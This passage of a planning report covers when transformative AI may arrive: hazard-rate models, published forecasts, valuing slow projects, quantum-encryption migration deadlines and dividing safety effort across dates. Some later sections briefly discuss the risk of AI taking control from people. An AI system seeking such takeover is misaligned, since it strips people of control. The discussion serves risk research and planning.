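The hazard rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each one is. It falls from 11% a year at the start to about 4.6%. (With the formula for whole years, (1 − h)^t, the results would be 12% and 4.1%.)

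| Years without arrival | Chance of waiting that long, seen from today | Chance that the fast rate is true | Hazard rate per year | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 11% | 9 years |
| 5 | 64% | 29% | 7.2% | 18 years |
| 10 | 48% | 14% | 4.6% | 27 years |
| 20 | 34% | 3% | 2.5% | 33 years |

The last column shows that if AI has not arrived after ten years, the median further wait is three times as long as it was at the start, because the delay suggests that the slow rate is the true one. The ministry would therefore be wrong to think in 2036 that AI must be overdue.

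It would also be wrong to average the two rates at the start and treat the result, 11% a year, as fixed. This would put the chance of no arrival during its twenty-year strategy at 11% instead of 34%, because it ignores the possibility that the slower rate applies every year.

The hazard rate falls in this example only because nobody learns anything except that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Actual forecasters learn much more, and in 2026 several brought their dates forward because they saw faster progress than they had expected.

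The ministry also has to adjust for the stage it cares about. If the two rates describe when a capability first exists, the chance that it will exist within twenty years is 66%. If serious effects on jobs take another ten years, they will fall within the twenty-year strategy only if the capability arrives in the first ten years, and the chance of that is 52%. If the length of the delay is uncertain, the ministry would need a probability distribution for it too.

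### Current forecasts

Ord's distribution, published in a March 2026 essay, has a median of 2038. He also reports Kokotajlo's distribution, which peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak.

Forecasts made in the autumn put arrival earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Earlier in 2026, he had said three to five years. Inc. Russia reports that his colleague Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, but it does not define AGI.

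| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
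| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | March 2026 | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Peak 2028; median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Can replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
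| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain only some of the spread. Kokotajlo's threshold requires at least as much skill as the panel's, so if only their definitions differed, his date should be about the same or later. His median is twenty years earlier, so he and the panel must disagree about AI itself.

The forecasts also go out of date quickly. In March, Kokotajlo's 80% interval began in 2027. By November, his group thought an AI with roughly the same abilities might well arrive before the end of 2027.

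### The case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, choosing a narrow range of dates requires too much confidence that the others are wrong. He therefore thinks planners shouldn't try to work out whether the early or the late forecasts are right. If two people are equally good judges, each will be closer to the truth than the other about half the time. The forecasters also draw on different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all the evidence.

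He adds that most forecasters already have broad distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot. Ord suggests that mixing the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

Mixing means averaging the probabilities that different people give to each year. The two-rate example mixes, with equal weight, the views of one expert who puts the chance of arrival at 20% a year and another who puts it at 2%. The mixture keeps both the early and the late dates. Averaging the experts' mean waits of 5 and 50 years would give 27.5 years, which neither expert expects.

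#### Whether some forecasters deserve more weight

Ord's argument depends on the forecasters being about equally good, and their recent track records suggest that they aren't. Among the groups that Todd scored, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

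A planner can include this in the mixture. Suppose the expert who believes in the fast rate assigned twice as much probability to what happened as the expert who believes in the slow rate. The odds on the fast rate then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and the chance of arrival within ten years rises from 52% to 64%. That is a substantial change, but it still leaves a 36% chance that arrival will take longer.

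How far to go depends on whether skill at short forecasts carries over to arrival dates. Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and other things that can be checked within a year or two. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment and economic output yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect benchmark scores to rise quickly can still expect a late arrival because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, so rising scores don't refute their view.

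The AI Futures Project has the most detailed models, so its record is a good test of forecasting. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. But the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group then moved its dates earlier, first in April and again in November. It now infers from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August, the chance of this was below 4% even in its most aggressive model.

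A group that publishes its errors deserves more weight than one that doesn't. But a model whose predicted dates move by years in both directions within twelve months isn't a reason to discard other groups' forecasts.

#### Whether the forecasts are independent

Ten forecasts that use the same data provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. If the odds of an early arrival start at 1:1, two independent findings that each double the odds raise them to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If both findings come from the same measurement, the odds should rise only to 2:1, or 67%.

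The forecasts overlap a lot in their sources. Maresca fits a model to Metaculus, and the AI Futures Project relies on METR's measurements. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several extrapolations to estimate when AI could replace a company's human AI researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is limited evidence, because two of the methods depend on information about Anthropic. One extrapolates a chart Anthropic published, and another keeps only the runs of the group's model that match METR's findings about Anthropic. If Anthropic turns out to be unusual, both could be wrong in the same direction.

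Many people moved their dates because of that one METR report. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, moved his median arrival date for such an AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi, who puts the probability of a 2027 arrival at somewhat under 50%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. A sceptic would most want to read that analysis, because bottlenecks could stop the acceleration.

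Shared data weakens any argument from agreement, including Sarma and colleagues' view that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because several methods show it. It doesn't weaken Ord's argument in the same way, because he argues from disagreement. If people see the same charts and still differ by decades, they must be interpreting them differently, and more data may not bring them to agree. If anything, the ministry should make its distribution a bit broader than the published forecasts suggest, because those forecasts could all share a mistake.

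#### Whether breadth is an excuse

A forecast of "between 3 and 100 years" makes it easy to do nothing. A distribution that broad can also be a way to avoid reading the evidence, since almost nothing that happens will seem to contradict it. thezvi complains that many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing the same acceleration.

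Ord's distribution does make definite claims. It puts a 20% chance on arrival within five years, and he uses that figure to work out whether a book is worth writing. Someone who put the chance at 2% or 60% would sometimes choose differently, even if they also called themselves uncertain. The ministry can accept Ord's argument for a broad distribution without adopting his numbers. He made the estimate in March, before most of the year's evidence came in, so the ministry would need a reason to leave the numbers unchanged.

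To avoid using uncertainty as an excuse for vagueness, the ministry can write down how much weight it gives each forecast and what would change that weight. For example, it could say in advance that it will trust the early forecasts more if the length of real tasks AI completes inside companies starts to double every four months, and less if the gap Naam describes keeps growing.

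## Valuing a project that may finish too late

Once the ministry has an arrival distribution, it can work out whether a slow project is still worth starting. Let *L* be the project's lead time, *B* its value if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and *A* whatever it is still worth if AI arrives first. Its expected value is

V = B × S(L) + A × (1 − S(L))

where S(L) is the survival probability at the finishing date. When *A* is zero, the share of its value that the project keeps is simply its chance of finishing in time.

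In the Forethought essay, Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice*, about the largest risks to humanity, he thought AI was too close for him to write another. He now believes he gave that concern too much weight. If a new book has a five-year lead time and there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. He admits that he would regret writing it in the other 20% of cases.

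A forecast that transformative AI will arrive much earlier need not change the decision. If the ministry put the chance of arrival within five years at 50% after seeing the autumn forecasts, a five-year project would keep half its original value. It would still be worth more than a quick project with a third of that original value.

### A steady hazard rate

Suppose the breakthrough can arrive at any moment, at a constant hazard rate λ. Over a short time *dt*, the chance that it doesn't arrive is 1 − λdt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole lead time gives a survival probability of e^(−λL). The ministry may also prefer benefits sooner for ordinary reasons, which it expresses as a discount rate *r*. That multiplies the payoff by e^(−rL), so if the project is worthless after the breakthrough, its value today is

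V = B × e^(−(r+λ)L)

Ord's 20% chance within five years implies e^(−5λ) = 0.8, so λ = ln(1.25)/5, or about 4.5% a year. (This is the continuous rate equivalent to the 4.4% annual chance used earlier.) With a discount rate of 3%, a five-year project keeps 69% of its value, compared with 86% with discounting alone. Each further year of delay removes about 7% of the remaining value.

At 4.5% a year, a ten-year project has to be about 1.5 times as good as a one-year project to be worth choosing, before ordinary discounting. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. He offers no data for the "half", but an advantage of several times would easily exceed the required factor of 1.5.

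The formula treats the whole payoff as arriving on one day. That may be close enough for a book meant to influence policy before the breakthrough, but the ministry's seven-year qualification pays off over a career. Its first class has a 73% chance of graduating in time. If careers last forty years and the qualification becomes useless when AI arrives, the expected years of use per graduate are

e^(−0.045×7) × (1 − e^(−0.045×40)) / 0.045 ≈ 13.5

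That is 34% of a full career. A ministry that counted only the chance of graduating in time would overstate the course's value by a factor of two.

Economists arrived at the rule by studying natural resources. In *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal asked how fast an economy should use up a resource like oil when a substitute may be invented at an unknown date. They showed that, under certain conditions, the economy can plan as if no substitute were coming, provided it adds the hazard rate to its discount rate. It then uses the oil faster, because any oil left in the ground may become worthless. In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty* (1981), Dasgupta and Stiglitz also studied how an uncertain arrival date affects the rate of depletion.

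The shortcut works if the economy's choices don't affect the arrival date and if nothing it has saved matters once the substitute exists. The planner also has to know the hazard rate. If the rate changes from year to year, the planner has to add up the yearly rates instead of multiplying one rate by *L*.

The condition about savings is the hardest for the ministry to meet. Households in Maresca's model save more when they expect AI, because their wealth still matters after it arrives. The same hazard rate can therefore be a reason to use up one asset and to build up another. An accountancy course is like the oil, and a pension reserve may be more like the households' savings.

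### When the hazard rate is uncertain

A planner who fixes an uncertain hazard rate at its average understates the chance of a long wait, and therefore undervalues slow projects.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used the same mathematics to explain how people value delayed rewards. In experiments, people discount the near future at a higher yearly rate than the distant future. A known, constant risk of losing the reward can't explain that pattern, but an unknown risk can. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the calculation. This review weights each possible hazard rate by the probability that it is the true one. For one particular spread of rates, with mean *k*, the share of value left after *t* years is exactly

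1 / (1 + kt)

With a mean rate of 4.5%, a project that takes thirty years keeps 43% of its value, compared with 26% at a constant 4.5%. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions leave no role for impatience. This loss of value therefore comes entirely from risk, so the ministry can still add its ordinary discount rate.

The two-rate example, with its even chance of 20% or 2% a year, shows the same pattern:

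| Years until the project finishes | Share of value left | Average hazard rate over the wait | Share left at a fixed 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 64% | 9.0% | 58% |
| 10 | 48% | 7.4% | 33% |
| 30 | 28% | 4.3% | 4% |

Nearly all the value of a thirty-year project comes from the possibility that the slow rate is true, so a fixed 11% makes the project look about seven times less valuable than it is. (The averages cover the whole wait, which is why the ten-year figure of 7.4% is higher than the 4.6% hazard rate that applies at the end of the ten years.)

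Discounting the distant future less steeply is often criticized because it can make people reverse their plans. Someone may plan to wait for a larger reward next year, then take the smaller one when it is about to become available. The ministry can avoid this if it keeps updating its forecast as time passes without AI. Suppose it can choose between a scheme worth 60 that takes five years and a scheme worth 100 that takes fifteen. In the two-rate example, their expected values are 38 and 40. If the ministry faces the same choice five years later and AI has not arrived, the values are 45 and 54, because the slow rate has become more likely. A ministry that went back to 11% at every review would get 35 and 19 each time, and would never start the slower scheme.

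### The latest safe start

The ministry can also turn the calculation round. It chooses the largest chance of finishing too late that it will accept, finds the date by which AI has that chance of arriving, and subtracts the lead time. For the seven-year qualification, the results are:

| Accepted chance of being late | Latest start at a steady 4.5% a year | Latest start in the two-rate example |
|---|---|---|
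| 20% | 2 years ago | Nearly 5 years ago |
| 30% | In 11 months | Over 3 years ago |
| 50% | In 8 years | In 2 years |

The results in the table depend on both the forecast and how much risk the ministry will accept. How much risk to accept is a decision for the ministry that forecasting cannot settle.

A project can still be worthwhile after its latest safe start has passed. If the ministry will accept only a 20% chance of being late, it should have started the qualification two years ago, but starting now would still give the course a 73% chance of producing graduates before AI arrives. For a project that brings a benefit, expected value is usually the better test. The latest safe start matters more when being late does serious harm, such as when other people depend on a protection that has stopped working.

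### Encryption and quantum computers

Encryption is such a case, although the breakthrough here is a different one. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects much of the internet, and nobody knows when anyone will build one. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, gave an overview of the problem, and planners still use a test that carries his name. Let *M* be the time an organisation needs to move to encryption that resists quantum computers, *K* the number of years its data must stay secret, and *Z* the time until the machine exists. The organisation needs to act now if

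M + K > Z

The secrecy period counts because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once the machine exists. Data the organisation sends under the old encryption on the last day of the migration must stay secret for another *K* years.

Suppose the ministry needs seven years to migrate its pension systems and the records must stay secret for thirty. The old encryption then has to hold for 37 years. Since *Z* is unknown, the useful quantity is the chance that the machine arrives within that time. At a hazard rate of only 2% a year, that chance is 52%.

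Migration cannot protect data that attackers have already copied. But each year of delay exposes another year of records, so starting late is still much better than not starting. The ministry can also begin with the records that must stay secret longest.

#### Official deadlines

The United States brought its deadlines forward in June 2026. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires the federal budget office to instruct agencies that, by 31 December 2030, they must change how their most important systems establish encryption keys. Agencies have until 31 December 2031 to change digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. The instructions do not cover national security systems. The order also calls for a proposed rule that would require government contractors to meet the new standards by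 the end of 2030.

The extra year for signatures fits Mosca's test. A signature that only proves identity at login has almost no secrecy period, because forging it after the session gains an attacker little. Signatures on documents or software that stay in use for decades need earlier attention.

Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) describes the size of the change. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House attributed the new schedule to the accelerating quantum industry.

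#### Falling hardware estimates

Much of the recent change has come from calculations. Researchers have steadily lowered their estimates of how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, an attacker would need to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimated that fewer than a million error-prone qubits could do it in under a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million, assuming the same kind of hardware.

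Later estimates are lower still, but they assume different machines. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports on a March 2026 study of computers that use single atoms held by lasers. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the requirements for cat qubits, a type of superconducting qubit with strong built-in protection against one of the two main kinds of error. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) discusses a design called Pinnacle.

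| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Grid with links between neighbours; 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Pinnacle, by March 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Each qubit linked to ten others |
| Single-atom study, March 2026 | 26,000 | About seven months | Atoms held by lasers |
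| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip |
| The same, with weaker protection | About 45,000 | At least 3.14 days | Cat qubits that go about an hour without a bit flip |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. For this reason, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* excludes designs with more aggressive hardware assumptions from its historical comparison. It treats an ordinary grid of half a million qubits as the better understood way to break elliptic-curve encryption, another common type, even though a machine like Pinnacle would need far fewer qubits.

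The cat-qubit estimate depends mainly on bit flips, errors that turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Doubling the rate of the other kind of error would raise the requirement only from 22,593 to 25,673 qubits. But the estimate assumes a hundred years without a bit flip, far longer than researchers have measured. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports a result of 44 minutes from Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits and employs most of the team. That gap makes the 45,000-qubit estimate the more realistic of the two, though nobody has a working machine of either size. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* covered it.

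Even so, the comparable estimates fell by a factor of more than 20 in six years. If builders doubled the number of usable qubits every two years, and nothing else held them back, a target 20 times smaller would bring the arrival date forward by

2 × log₂(20) ≈ 8.6 years

Quality probably holds the builders back more than numbers do, so the real change is likely to be smaller. But a planner who tracked only the size of existing machines would have missed it. The ministry faces the same problem when it tracks the computing power used to train AI, because better methods can reduce the amount that transformative AI requires.

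#### Why a deadline is not a forecast

Gidney supports draft US standards that would discourage vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow.

A work deadline depends on a forecast, the harm of being late, the cost of the work and how much risk people will accept. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, the machine has only about an 8% chance of existing by the end of 2030. Someone who believed that could still support the 2030 deadline, because an 8% chance of exposing a government's secrets is high and many of them must stay secret for decades after the migration.

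The deadline in the American order is therefore not an official prediction that quantum computers will break encryption in 2030. If no such machine exists in 2031, that won't show that the deadline was wrong. Deadlines can also move when the forecast hasn't changed, as the deadline for the Thames Barrier decision did. If a government found that its migration would take longer than planned, it would likewise have to start earlier.

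### Where the simple rule needs adjusting

#### Projects that keep their value

The ministry can easily forget *A*, the value a project still has if the breakthrough arrives before it is finished. If a five-year project would still be worth a quarter as much in that case, it keeps 85% of its value, rather than the 80% it would keep if *A* were zero.

For some projects *A* is larger than *B*. Suppose the ministry spends three years preparing to collect a tax on company profits. It values this at 10 if wages still fund pensions when the system is ready, and at 40 if AI has already broken the link between them. At a hazard rate of 4.5%, the expected value is

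0.874 × 10 + 0.126 × 40 ≈ 13.8

Doubling the hazard rate to 9% raises the project's value to about 17.1. Adding the hazard rate to the discount rate here would wrongly lower that value, penalizing the project for being most useful in the case it was meant for.

#### Partial results and stopping early

Many projects produce something useful before they finish. If the parts are worth *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, and become ready at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the value is

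V = b₁ × S(t₁) + b₂ × S(t₂) + …

At 4.5% a year, a qualification worth 100 after seven years has an expected value of 73. If the ministry splits it into short courses, with 30 of the 100 available after two years, another 30 after four and the rest after seven, the expected value rises to 82 even though the total hasn't changed. In this case, the ministry should therefore accept a loss of quality worth up to about 11% of the total in return for earlier results.

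Spending and effort may stop early too. If Ord gave up his book when transformative AI arrived, he would do about 90% of the work on average. The book keeps 80% of its value for 90% of the effort, so its value per hour of work falls by only about 11%. A project that needs most of its money at the start gets much less of this benefit.

#### Payoffs that change during the wait

A project can lose value even if transformative AI doesn't arrive. In the Forethought essay, Ord expects that if it arrives in 2035, the government, the leading AI companies and public attitudes to AI will differ from today's. A plan built around one current minister or company could be obsolete long before AI arrives, so its effective discount rate is higher than r + λ.

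Other projects grow over time. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people had joined within 17 years, which is average growth of about 65% a year from the two founders and far above any hazard rate discussed here. But Ord chose a successful example, and most new organisations don't grow that fast. If a project's payoff grows at a rate *g* during a wait, its value changes at g − r − λ a year, so waiting increases its value only while g is greater than r + λ.

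#### Work that changes the arrival date

The rule also assumes that the project doesn't affect the arrival date. The ministry's retraining service is too small to do so, but regulations that slow AI development, or research that speeds it up, could change the hazard rate for everyone. Dasgupta and Heal's shortcut then fails, because the planner must also count the change's effect on other projects.

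Suppose the ministry has other seven-year projects worth 1,000 in total, all of which would become worthless if AI arrived before they finished. With a hazard rate of 4.5% a year, their expected value is 730. A measure that lowered the rate to 4% would raise that value to about 756, so it would be worth about 26 to the ministry, plus any other benefits. Research that raised the rate by the same half point would reduce the expected value by about 25. The researchers would have no reason to consider that loss unless somebody made them pay for it.

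## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Besides judging individual projects, the ministry has to divide its staff and money between measures that help if transformative AI arrives soon and measures that help if it arrives late. Preparing only for the most likely period is risky, as Ord shows in the Forethought essay by dividing Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms. Kokotajlo's chance of arrival is 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

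A better rule also counts leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if the breakthrough arrives at a given time. If *p* is the chance of arrival in a period and *m* is the leverage of work aimed at that period, an extra unit of effort is worth

v = p × m

The ministry should put each extra unit of effort where *v* is highest. Leverage usually falls as more people take up the best opportunities, so the values eventually become equal and the ministry has no reason to keep shifting effort.

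### Why the less likely period can deserve more effort

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies this rule to AI safety, the work of preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. If AI arrives soon, only a small field will have worked on the problem for a few years. If it arrives in fifty years, many more people will have had time to help. An extra person therefore makes a bigger difference if AI arrives soon.

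How much bigger depends on how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows this even roughly, so solving it might take ten person-years or ten thousand. Each doubling of total effort then adds about the same chance of success, so going from 10 units to 20 helps about as much as going from 90 to 180. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort *x*, so an extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. The value of that unit is therefore proportional to *p*/*x*.

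Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and would get 10 units of effort in total, while late arrival has an 80% chance and would get 90. An extra unit is worth

- 0.2 / 10 = 0.020 if it goes to the early case
- 0.8 / 90 ≈ 0.009 if it goes to the late case

Preparing for early arrival has more than twice the expected value of preparing for late arrival, even though early arrival is only a quarter as likely. It would remain the better choice until the probability of early arrival fell to 10%.

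Moving 10 units to the early case would make the two values equal, at 0.2/20 and 0.8/80, or 0.010 each, so there is no reason to move more. With logarithmic returns, the best division gives each period a share of total effort equal to its probability. The early case deserves more in this example only because its 20% probability exceeds its 10% share of the effort.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, for estimates. Early arrival meant within twenty years, and late arrival meant in the five decades after that. In the median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but the late problem would get ten times as much work. Work on the early problem was also 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what would be useful. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so extra work on the early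 problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

That calculation assumes today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field grows in proportion to the work it has already received. A 1% boost today would then remain a 1% boost when AI arrives, and with logarithmic returns it is worth the same whatever the date. The comparison therefore depends on how much work each problem has had so far. The late problem had received three times as much, so the ratio of early to late value was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late problem about 1.5 times as valuable.

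He expected the truth to lie between the two results, and concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other. The inputs were too uncertain to support even that with much confidence, since the direct-work calculation gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and 153 with their highest. The estimates are also old. His "soon" period ends in 2035, and a planner who now thinks the two periods equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1. If the other inputs had stayed the same, both calculations would then favour the early case, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1, but those inputs have probably changed because the field has grown a lot since 2015.

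### What else changes with the date

#### Knowledge, growth and sequence

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord wrote that the further away a threat to humanity's whole future is, the harder it is to see what would help. He called this difficulty, one of several, nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on the wrong part of the problem, or on a part that others would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done at that time would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done closer to the danger.

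Work that increases later effort is less affected by this, because money, influence and trained people can move to whatever turns out to matter. Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended more recruitment, training and strategy over the following decade, and more specific research after that.

His numbers are guesses he made when he expected transformative AI in 25 to 35 years. His median date is now only twelve years away. That weakens both halves of the argument, because planners can see the problem more clearly and recruitment has less time to compound.

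Some work also has to happen in sequence. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and the ministry can't produce graduates in two years by hiring twice as many teachers. Ord was least certain about this factor in research, where examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. A university course or a new profession clearly needs an earlier start.

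The result of the worked example can reverse when a task has to start early. Many of the 90 units in the late case come from people who will start work years from now, too late to help with a task that someone has to begin today. If such a task will get only 20 units in time, an extra unit is worth 0.8/20 = 0.040, twice as much as in the early case. Before the ministry puts off work that would matter in the late case, it should therefore ask whether somebody else could still do that work in 2035.

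#### How likely things are to go well

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on both sides. One reason to focus on early arrival is "firefighting". Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may believe that most of the danger lies in an unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready. One reason to focus on late arrival is "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for planning around the few cards that could still win the game. Someone who expects disaster may see almost no hope in an early arrival but some in a late one.

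Both pieces of advice can follow from the same S-shaped curve linking preparation to the chance of success, *q*, although they sound contradictory. More preparation helps little when failure or success is nearly certain, and helps most when the odds are even. On the standard version of the curve, each extra unit of preparation raises *q* in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*). The table applies this to two imaginary planners who both put the chance of early arrival at 20%.

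| Planner | Chance of success if AI is early | Chance of success if AI is late | Value of an extra unit, early | Value of an extra unit, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 95% | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Pessimist | 1% | 20% | 0.002 | 0.128 |

The optimist slightly favours the early case, while the pessimist favours the late one by about 65 to 1. They agree about the arrival date, so a better forecast of it wouldn't settle their disagreement.

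The S-shaped curve also shows a weakness in Cotton-Barratt's argument, which relies on logarithmic returns, where the first few units of work are the most valuable. If a problem needs a minimum amount of work before anything improves, adding one unit to an effort far below that minimum achieves very little. The ministry will often be able to tell which kind of problem it faces. For example, ten more retraining places help ten more people, but a computer system for paying emergency benefits is no use when only a tenth of it has been built.

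### Different dates for workers and funders

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares leverage in three cases, where AI becomes able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is. Forethought calls it a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

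Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. The first is to reduce the risk that AI takes control from people. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is to make that future better, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

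In both cases, success in one area is worth more if the other area also goes well. The same is true of smaller plans. When the ministry retrains people for jobs that pay into a pension fund, those people benefit more from the contributions if the fund survives.

To compare the value of a future without a takeover, each author estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. They asked whether the world would avoid:

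- control of nearly all resources by fewer than 20 people
- another catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic
- leaders whose values aren't good enough
- serious mistakes in how people develop their values or bargain with those who disagree

| Estimated value of a future without AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

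Both put the value about 30–50% higher for 2035 than for 2027. The main reason is that a very early and fast breakthrough makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. The value falls again by 2045 because they expect authoritarian governments, China's in particular, to have more influence. (Taylor's four printed estimates for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. That would make her figure for 2035 about 75% higher than the one for 2045, instead of the 93% in the note.)

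Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can do this, because they can start at once. For funders, they favour dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, when new organisations have no time to form and new researchers have no time to train. A slower breakthrough might also let funders pay for large numbers of AI workers that people can still control.

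For work on improving a future without a takeover, they tentatively favour planning for AI that arrives around 2045. They expect a takeover to be less likely if AI arrives then, so the improvements are more likely to matter.

A planner still has to weight the comparison by how likely each case is. Someone who thinks the 2027 case is half as likely as the 2035 case would need between 2.6 and 3 times as much risk reduction to favour the 2027 case. Someone who took the November forecasts at face value might think the 2027 case is more likely.

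The 30–50% figure isn't very reliable. The authors admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 case first. They also shared arguments, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The advice to workers and funders is more reliable because it depends mostly on how quickly each group can use their resources.

### How fast to spend a fund

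Someone with a fund also has to decide how much to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model for calculating this. The model is now mainly of historical interest because its inputs are funding levels and forecasts from 2022.

The model has a single funder who starts with $4 billion. Each year, the funder spends some money on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest, which grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget, for example, makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Influence fades by half in under three years. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and an S-shaped curve turns preparation into a chance of success. The model weights that chance by the probability that AGI arrives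 in each year, and a computer searches for the spending plan with the best overall result.

The best average rates for 2022–2030 ranged from about 5% to 35% of the fund a year:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A harder safety problem can call for faster or slower spending, depending on when AGI is likely to arrive. If it is likely to arrive by 2030, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve, but if it is likely to take until 2050, the funder can let the money grow and make the attempt later.

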